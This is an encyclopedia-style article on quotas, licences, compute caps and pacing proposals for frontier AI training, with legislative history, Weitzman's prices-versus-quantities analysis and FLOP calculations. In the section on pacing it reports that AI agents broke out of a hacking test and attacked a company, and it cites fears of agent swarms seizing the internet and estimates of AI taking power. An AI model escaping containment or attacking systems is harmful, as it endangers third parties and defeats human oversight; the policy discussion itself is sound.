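# Quotas and licences for training frontier AI models

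## What quotas and licences for AI training are

A quota on AI training is a government limit on how much advanced AI development may take place in a given period. The limit could apply to the number of large training runs, the computation used in them, or the number of new models that companies release. A licence is permission that a company must get from an authority before it trains or releases a model. The authority can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Proposals often combine the two. Licensing keeps out developers and models that fail a standard, while a quota also holds back some that would have passed.

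Quotas and licences both concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few companies can afford to build these models. They do so in stages, and a government can intervene at each one.

### How developers make and use a frontier model

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. Anyone who has the file can run the model. As Smith notes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), a legal analysis for the website Lawfare, the weights start out random, so the model can do nothing useful at first. Training is the long computation that turns those random values into useful ones.

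The first stage of training is pretraining, in which thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a cluster, process an enormous collection of text and other data. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software compares the prediction with the real fragment, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. After trillions of fragments, the model has picked up grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. UA.News, in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), describes pretraining as the most expensive and time-consuming stage.

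In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on human ratings, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and carries out long tasks. A company can post-train the same pretrained model many times, so its products can improve a good deal without a new pretraining run. A rule that counted only pretraining runs would not cover that improvement.

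Companies usually use a new model internally before releasing it to customers. Staff write software and run experiments with it, including experiments that feed into the next model. The company then either keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, or publishes them as an open-weight model, as Meta did with its Llama models. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded.

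Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it, whether the user is an employee or a customer. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run many copies at the same time (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

Engineers measure all this work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimals, and the total number of FLOP in training gives the size of a run. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six FLOP per weight for each token of data (a token is a word or part of a word), and inference at about two FLOP per weight for each token that the model processes. Take a model with 100 billion weights and a training set of 10 trillion tokens:

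- Training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- One answer of 1,000 tokens: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

The training run takes as much computation as 30 billion such answers. Real runs have grown quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ten-thousandfold increase.

Training a model takes computation, data, algorithms and skilled people. Regulators take most interest in computation because it leaves physical traces, including chips that an inspector can count. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to control, whereas large clusters draw a lot of power and depend on chips from a very concentrated supply chain.

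### Where a government could require permission

A government could first require a licence before any training, when a company assembles its hardware. Smith describes a scheme with three licences, using the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI as an example. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a frontier model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. In simpler versions, a developer would need either a single licence, obtained at the start and kept throughout, or a release licence, which the authority would grant only if the developer could show that it had trained the model safely and securely.

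The second opportunity for regulation is the start of pretraining, where Belfield expects requirements to tighten gradually. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned run. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear power plant operators already prepare. Eventually a regulator might have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

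Internal use has received more attention since these 2024 schemes, because a model that helps build its successor can affect the world well before any customer sees it. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislative principles that would require companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they begin using it in-house, and when they release it. The authorities could block any of these steps if the danger were unacceptable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay.

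Release is the last point at which a regulator can intervene, and rules at this stage most resemble ordinary product regulation. A regulator who waits until then can test the finished model, which helps because developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. But by that time the weights exist and can be stolen. Smith gives the example of a powerful model trained on a poorly secured cluster and promptly stolen by a rival state. A rule that applied only to release would not prevent this. At the start of training, the regulator can still stop the model from being created, but it has to forecast what the model will be able to do. This is the main reason why rules for the early stages rely on the planned amount of computation, which is a rough measure of capability that a regulator can know in advance.

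### Reports, licences, quotas and moratoria

The mildest of the four instruments is a reporting duty, which requires a company to tell the government or the public what it is doing but not to get anyone's consent. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computation between AI research, safety research and service to customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Such a duty doesn't limit anything by itself, but Lifland recommends it as a first step because nobody could enforce a limit without those figures.

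Under a licence, a company may not proceed until the authority agrees, but any number of companies may qualify. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would create a licence of this type as well as banning artificial superintelligence. Companies would need federal authorisation to develop or distribute models above a certain level, and separate approval before deployment, as Tom's Guide explains in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

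A quota starts by fixing how much training is allowed. If a law allowed four large training runs a year and six companies applied, two would have to wait, even if all six had excellent safety records. Published proposals for AI are rarely this simple. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) comes close, proposing a limit on the share of a company's computation that goes into making models more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. A limit on a share is looser than a limit on an amount, because a company that doubled its chips could double its research and still comply.

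A moratorium is a quota of zero, and the Sanders and Casar bill also includes one. From the day it took effect, the bill would ban anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning an advanced system, and ban companies from deploying those they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause has no set end date and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, so its length would depend on how fast Congress funded the department and how fast it could hire.

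As that bill illustrates, a country can use these instruments in sequence, with a moratorium first and licences after it, alongside a permanent ban on superintelligence. The instruments can also operate together. For example, a country could set an annual quota of 10²⁷ FLOP for all frontier training, with every licence for a run using up part of it. If three companies pass the safety review and receive licences for runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, only 10²⁶ FLOP remain. A fourth company with an equally good application must then shrink its run to a third of the planned size, wait for the new year or, if the law allows trade, buy a permit (one firm's portion of the quota) from another firm. The quota therefore limits the total compute available to companies that pass the safety review.

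Many bills go further than a reporting duty but stop short of requiring a licence. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Unlike a licence, this power lets a company proceed unless the government acts, so a slow or understaffed agency would let the company through rather than hold it up.

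### Origins in 2023

The idea of a legal limit on frontier training reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. The request was also hard to apply in practice, because an inspector cannot measure whether a system will be "more powerful than GPT-4" before its training run begins. Later drafters tried to fix this problem.

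Two months later, on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw licences from companies that broke safety standards. His proposal did not limit the number of licences. Later that year, the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, took up the suggestion and proposed a legislative framework that included licensing for advanced models.

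Congress did not enact it. In September 2025 the same two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would bar developers from deploying their systems unless they complied with an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. That bill has not become law either. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard. Altman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

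Reporting duties got furthest towards being put into practice. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and about very large computing clusters. The order set a numerical threshold where the letter had made only a vague comparison with GPT-4, but it required companies only to provide information, so they could still carry out training runs of any size. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The European Union's AI Act still uses a threshold of training computation to decide which models carry extra duties.

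### The position in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, no government was known to have a numerical quota on AI training in force. The evidence is strongest for the United States. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), published that day, lists the leading proposals in Congress: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports, transparency rules, "kill switches" and Sanders's ban on superintelligence. None yet had consensus support, and the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September is voluntary. For the rest of the world, the conclusion is based on the best-known laws. The European Union's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI impose duties on companies that offer certain models, but neither limits the number of such models.

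American export controls come closest to a numerical quota, but they cover chips rather than training. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by that date. A buyer that received its chips could divide them among any number of training runs.

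Some developers have voluntarily delayed or paused training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Each company chose how long to delay and can resume without anyone's permission.

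## The case for limiting quantity, and the case against it

A government that wants to reduce the risk from frontier AI could tax each FLOP used in training. It could set a safety standard and allow every model that meets it. It could make developers liable, with courts awarding damages after harm occurs. Or it could limit a quantity, such as the total computation that all firms may use for frontier training in a year.

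With a tax, the government has to guess how much training will follow, because firms know far better than it does what a model is worth to them. A tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, for example, would add $300 million to the cost of a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A firm that expected to earn $200 million from the model would cancel the run, while a firm that expected several billion would pay the tax and go ahead. Under a quota, the government knows how much training will take place but has to guess what the limit costs.

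A safety standard requires a test that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argue that neither scientists nor regulators have one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A quota can work without such a test, though it will also hold back models that would have done no harm. Liability needs no advance test either, but compensation comes only after the damage, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. In a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog thezvi, Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation and considers neither sufficient alone.

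### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Martin Weitzman, 1974) is the standard economic treatment of the choice between a tax and a quota. Weitzman considers a regulator who wants a firm to produce the right amount of some good. That is the amount at which marginal benefit, the value of one more unit, equals marginal cost, the cost of producing it. A regulator who knew both could get the same result by setting a price or ordering a quantity, so the choice matters only because the regulator is unsure of them.

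Weitzman's analysis requires a good that is desirable, so he uses clean air instead of pollution. For AI, the good is restraint, meaning computation that firms refrain from using for frontier training. Its cost is the products and profits they give up, and its benefit is the harm avoided.

Three numbers decide the outcome. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost, and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit of restraint prevents less harm than the last. If the regulator orders a quantity, the firm supplies exactly that. If the regulator sets a price, the firm supplies restraint until its marginal cost reaches the price, so when marginal cost turns out higher than expected by an amount α, the firm supplies α/C″ less. This has two effects:

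- The firm does less when restraint is expensive and more when it is cheap, which saves σ²/2C″ on average.
- The quantity swings around its target. A shortfall loses more benefit than an equal excess gains, so the swings change expected benefit by σ²B″/2C″², a negative amount.

Added together, they give the advantage of a price over a quantity:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

The price is better if Δ is positive, and the quantity is better if Δ is negative. The table works through a case where the marginal benefit curve is steeper than the marginal cost curve, then the same case with the slopes swapped.

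| | B″ = −4, C″ = 1 | B″ = −1, C″ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost saved by using a price | 0.5σ² | 0.125σ² |
| Change in benefit from the swings | −2σ² | −0.031σ² |
| Δ | −1.5σ² | +0.094σ² |
| Better instrument | Quantity | Price |

The loss from the wrong choice is sixteen times as large in the first case as in the second. Weitzman himself noted that a price can go disastrously wrong if benefits are sharply curved or marginal costs are nearly flat, but has a very large advantage only in a narrow set of circumstances. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, describe a real example of the second case, a fishery for schooling fish in which marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. They conclude that a tax would probably do better there than tradable quotas.

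### Which case AI resembles

If the harm from AI rises sharply once models pass some level of capability, AI resembles the first case. Slightly too much restraint wastes some money, but slightly too little lets a developer train a model past that level. Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. He also describes an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be foolish to announce a price for flights and hope that enough planes turned up.

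If harm instead grows steadily, with each improvement bringing somewhat more fraud or workplace disruption, the marginal benefit of limiting training is nearly flat and a tax would work better than a quota. No one has measured this curve for AI, so the case for a quota depends on a belief about catastrophic thresholds that cannot be derived from the formula.

Two of Weitzman's extensions give some support to limiting quantity. Prices gain an advantage when there are many producers with independent costs, because a single price shifts the work to those who can do it most cheaply. But frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and they use similar technology. Prices also do worse when marginal cost and marginal benefit rise together. That is plausible for AI, because firms would be most likely to pay a tax on the training runs they value most, and those runs may produce the most capable,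 and perhaps the most dangerous, models.

Weitzman's derivation also assumes that errors about cost are small and that the curves are smooth near the target. A sudden jump in harm would violate the smoothness assumption, so the formula cannot be expected to give a usable number for AI. Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the basic comparison because it affects both instruments equally, but for AI it is the largest uncertainty. A regulator who does not know where the danger begins can set a quota too high as easily as a tax too low.

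Weitzman's model also assumes that the regulated quantity is the one that matters, but a training quota limits computation, while the harm depends on capability. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so a fixed quota would gradually stop limiting capability. Weitzman also set aside monitoring, enforcement and politics, any of which might be decisive in practice.

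Later work partly fills two other gaps. Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2016), let the government revise its policy and let firms trade regulated quantities over time. In their basic case, a government that seeks the greatest net benefit can reach the ideal outcome by updating quantities over time, and prices are never preferable. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extends the analysis to several governments that pollute one another's territory and act strategically. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose by the original rule. That result helps a country choose between a tax and a quota, but it doesn't settle whether the country should restrain its own firms when a rival does not, which was the subject of much of the political argument in 2026.

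### The argument for pacing in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), published a week later, takes pacing to mean moderating when developers build AI above a specified capability in a given jurisdiction.

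The American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) identifies three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, such automation would be dangerous, and the option to pace it is a good response. The signatories did not argue for any of these in detail, so IFP looked for evidence itself. The first claim has the most support. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But as of August 2026, the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in overall capability. IFP considers the other two claims plausible but hard to measure.

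The fullest public case for slowing down is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which gives two reasons. First, AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. Second, in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

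He also says he would not have slowed down in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models do show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He wants evaluators inside every company, then limits that companies in democratic countries agree among themselves, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments.

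Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at six to twelve months. The agents' safeguards had been deliberately switched off and their test environment was badly configured, and an incident in those conditions is far from one that spans the whole internet. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) accordingly proposes a narrower remedy: certified containment of test environments, rapid reporting of incidents and full civil liability for negligent releases. Amodei replies that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Those incidents are a good reason to require better containment everywhere, but they give less support to the six-to-twelve-month forecast, which depends on how quickly capabilities grow.

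Companies might agree on limits without a law, but American competition law makes such agreements risky. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that courts could treat one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government limit would avoid much of this problem and would also cover firms that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Amodei calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026) quotes this passage, then argues that such rules would protect incumbents like Anthropic.

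Amodei's November outline for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), adds three proposals to the risk assessments and blocking powers already mentioned: embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI building better successors, which build better ones in turn) and safety requirements that rise with capability. None of these is a quota in the sense of a fixed number of runs or FLOP. The speed limit comes closest, because even a safe model would have to wait.

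Any such limit also delays benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, a year's delay would mean more deaths. IFP answers that a limit on the riskiest research would free chips and staff to spread existing AI more widely or to build tools for science. That would recover part of the loss, but not the benefits that only a more capable model could bring.

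### Limits that apply only past a threshold

Under IFP's own version of pacing, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. Nothing would change for companies below the thresholds. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from that research to wider use of existing AI, research that makes further automation safer, or society's defences against misuse.

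A limit that applies only if automated research speeds up progress enormously is politically attractive because both those who expect such a speed-up and those who expect little difference can accept it. IFP adds that AI might advance much faster than it does today even if automated research were paced. It also warns that if a serious incident occurs when the government is unprepared, public anger could lead to something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. For now, it recommends preparatory measures that would cost little or be useful even if the danger never materialises.

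In Weitzman's terms, a conditional limit takes effect where the marginal benefit of restraint turns steep, and costs little before that. It works only if somebody can recognise the threshold before it arrives. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at roughly the point where companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. But it points out that developers might pass more dangerous points before everyone agreed that the industry had reached this one. The government might also change its mind while it waited. The project's researchers therefore want to try moderate limits immediately, so that officials and companies learn how to operate them.

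### Regulating companies instead of models

Some opponents of compute limits accept the need for regulation but think lawmakers have chosen the wrong target. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to large AI developers, defined, for instance, as those that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation, rather than to particular models based on how much computation went into training them.

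Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models through post-training and longer computation for each answer rather than a much larger pretraining run. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at programming and mathematics.

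Even counting the FLOP is difficult, and any counting rule gives companies a way to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or the part of a run that the developer repeats after a failure. They also ask whether a small model counts if it uses a more efficient design discovered by a model above the threshold.

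Later developments have strengthened their criticism of rules based on pretraining. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computation fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%.

A regulator can, however, measure a quantity for a whole company. The AI Futures Project proposes that each frontier developer devote at least 70% of its computation to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results it publishes. The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable. Auditors would not need to decide where one training run ended and another began. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open which duties a covered company should have, so their argument is more about which companies a law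 should cover than whether it should contain a quota. A trigger based on spending would miss a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

### Whether limits would hand the lead to China

President Trump's objection applies to every version of pacing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" after Amodei's September essay, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. An American quota would bind American firms, while Chinese firms could train as much as their chips allowed. Amodei partly agrees. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them.

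The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American firms would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If the American models and algorithms were worse, Chinese developers would have less to copy or steal. The group estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether.

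ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) gets similar figures by a different method. Chinese models trail by six to seven months, measured by public release. Leading American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computation as Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation accounts for the difference of about six and a half months. So if American companies delayed each new model by an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

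These estimates are not independent, and the evidence on distillation is thin. The effect may also shrink. Anthropic reports early evidence that its new defences have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown will do less to slow China. The gains from tighter defences and from a slowdown's effect on China therefore cannot simply be added together.

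The figures also show that a national limit could provide a year or so of extra time at most, according to the AI Futures Project, which is the lower end of what Amodei asks for. Anything longer requires Chinese restraint, and the prospects for that were poor. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve American dominance.

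A second reply is that American companies cannot yet protect their model weights against a determined foreign state, so if they rush to finish a model, China could steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project argues that if firms slowed training while they improved security, the United States might have a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most.

Qian doubts that better estimates will settle anything. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. People cite China's talent, electricity and data as reasons to keep racing, although she thinks none of them makes up for its shortage of advanced chips. If policymakers never accept any lead as large enough, they will never treat Amodei's condition for pacing as met, whatever the measurements show.

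### Whether slowing down is enough

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar argue that pacing does not go far enough. Sanders compares AI development to driving towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. Casar says the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which is the purpose of their bill. Common Dreams reports a related criticism of Amodei's November proposals from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who says nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

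Figures from supporters of pacing somewhat strengthen this view. In an example from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes power from humanity. Strict limits on risk lower that to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The authors stress that they are highly uncertain and that the numbers are illustrative. A reader who found the numbers even roughly credible would still have reason to ask for more than a slowdown.

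Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that people would lose the benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument about authoritarian states is weaker against a pause that China also observed. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause, and complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how he would discover that he was wrong.

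During a long pause, chips would also go on accumulating without being used for frontier training. This unused capacity, known as an overhang, could allow a sudden leap in AI capabilities if the agreement broke down. A slowdown carries the same risk to a lesser degree. The AI Futures Project sees this mainly as a problem for international agreements, which could last for years or even decades. Within the United States alone, it favours a pause only as a stopgap until officials have rules for resuming training safely.

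## Limits on the number and size of training runs

A government can limit frontier training by capping the number of large training runs, for example at four a year across the country. Or it can set a compute cap, which is a ceiling on the FLOP used in one run, for one model or by one firm over a year.

### Counting runs

A cap on the number of training runs needs a legal definition of a run. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include one in the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their definition covers any computation that optimises a model's parameters (its weights), including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, often on a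 small specialised dataset) and large searches for good settings.

A quota that counted every training run would cover far too much. Developers test their designs in many small runs before a large one, and students fine-tune small models on a single chip. A quota of four runs a year could not include all of these, so the law would have to set a minimum size, such as 10²⁵ FLOP. Firms could then train any number of models just below the minimum, for example at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

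The law would also have to define when a run begins and ends. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails constantly, so developers save the model's weights at regular intervals and restart from the latest copy. A firm could use up its permit within a day if every restart counted as a new run. But if restarts never counted, it could keep a single run open for years, adding new data and selling intermediate versions. One solution is to treat all training on the same weights as one run until the developer puts the model to use. To handle changes of plan, Scher and colleagues propose that officials approve a list of small modifications before training starts and that the developer report each one it makes.

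Fine-tuning existing models raises a similar problem. Exempting it would let a firm keep improving a model it pretrained before the law took effect, but counting all of it would mean that thousands of small companies that adapt open-weight models need permits.

Even if "training run" were perfectly defined, a limit on the number of runs would not limit their size. Four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP and four runs of 10²⁷ FLOP use up the same quota, although the second set takes ten times as much computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, a constant number of runs would use 25 times as much computation after two years. A quota might even speed up the growth, since a firm with only one permit has an incentive to make its run as large as it can, just as fishing companies built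 bigger boats when governments limited the number of boats.

### Calculating the size of a run

A compute cap directly limits the size of a training run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Engineers write this as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the computation, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

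Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a firm wants a model with a trillion parameters (N = 10¹²):

- Tokens allowed: D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 17 trillion.
- Speed of the cluster: 100,000 chips at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each give 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.
- Duration: 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The assumed speed is about 40% of the maximum for Nvidia's H100 chip with 16-bit numbers. A cap on each run alone would still let this cluster train twelve such models a year, and a cluster ten times as large could train each one in three days. To limit the total as well, the government would need an annual ceiling or a limit on the number of permits.

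The firm can also use its allowance to train a model half as large on twice as many tokens. The smaller model would be cheaper to run afterwards.

An inspector who uses the formula should count only the parameters that the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

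The type of number matters too, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the law counted each 8-bit operation as half a FLOP, developers could fit twice as many of them under the cap. Scher and colleagues would count either the raw total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers would not let developers fit more operations under the cap.

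### Adding up the parts

A developer can split a model's training into several stages, so a cap on its size needs a rule for adding them together. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on graded attempts) or other material modification. The European Union's AI Act counts the computing power used in all activities intended to improve a model before release, and its preamble lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples.

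Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate ten trillion tokens. That is a fifth of a 10²⁶ FLOP cap, so a law that excluded it would leave out a substantial part of the computation used to develop the new model.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer may use only some of them to adjust the weights. If the model generates ten tokens for each one used in training, generating them takes about 20 FLOP per parameter and training takes six. A rule that counted only the training would miss more than three-quarters of the computation.

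Several models may be built from the same pretrained model. To decide whether any of them exceeds a threshold, a regulator should include the shared pretraining in each model's total. For an annual quota, the regulator should count the shared pretraining only once, or the same run would count against the firm's quota several times.

Guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025 treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

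The MIRI draft has a separate ceiling for post-training, which also covers all further training of models made before the treaty. But both ceilings apply to single runs, and the article that sets them has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. Read literally, the article would allow a developer to post-train a model five times, at just under the limit each time. Inspectors could still refuse the later runs, because they would have to approve each one.

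### Existing and proposed thresholds

Most of the compute figures in laws and bills are thresholds at which duties begin, and a developer that accepts those duties can train a model of any size. The table compares the main thresholds and shows how long the cluster in the example above would take to reach each one.

| Training computation | Time on 100,000 chips | Where it appears | What happens above it |
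|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 4 minutes | MIRI draft treaty | The developer must report the run and get approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | 42 minutes | MIRI draft treaty | Ban on post-training |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | MIRI draft treaty | Ban on all training |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | EU AI Act | The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, report incidents and protect the weights |
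| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | ControlAI proposal | The developer needs a licence to train |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer must report serious incidents, and large developers must publish safety plans |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29 days | Hawley and Blumenthal's federal bill | The developer must take part in government evaluation before deployment |

GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was above the European threshold in 2023. If the compute used in the largest runs then grew fivefold a year, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP about a year later.

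The licence threshold comes from *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent superintelligence. Applicants would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a model down. Data centres and cloud providers would need a separate licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100 chips. The two thresholds work well together because a data centre just below the second would need more than three years at full speed to reach the first, 10²⁵ FLOP.

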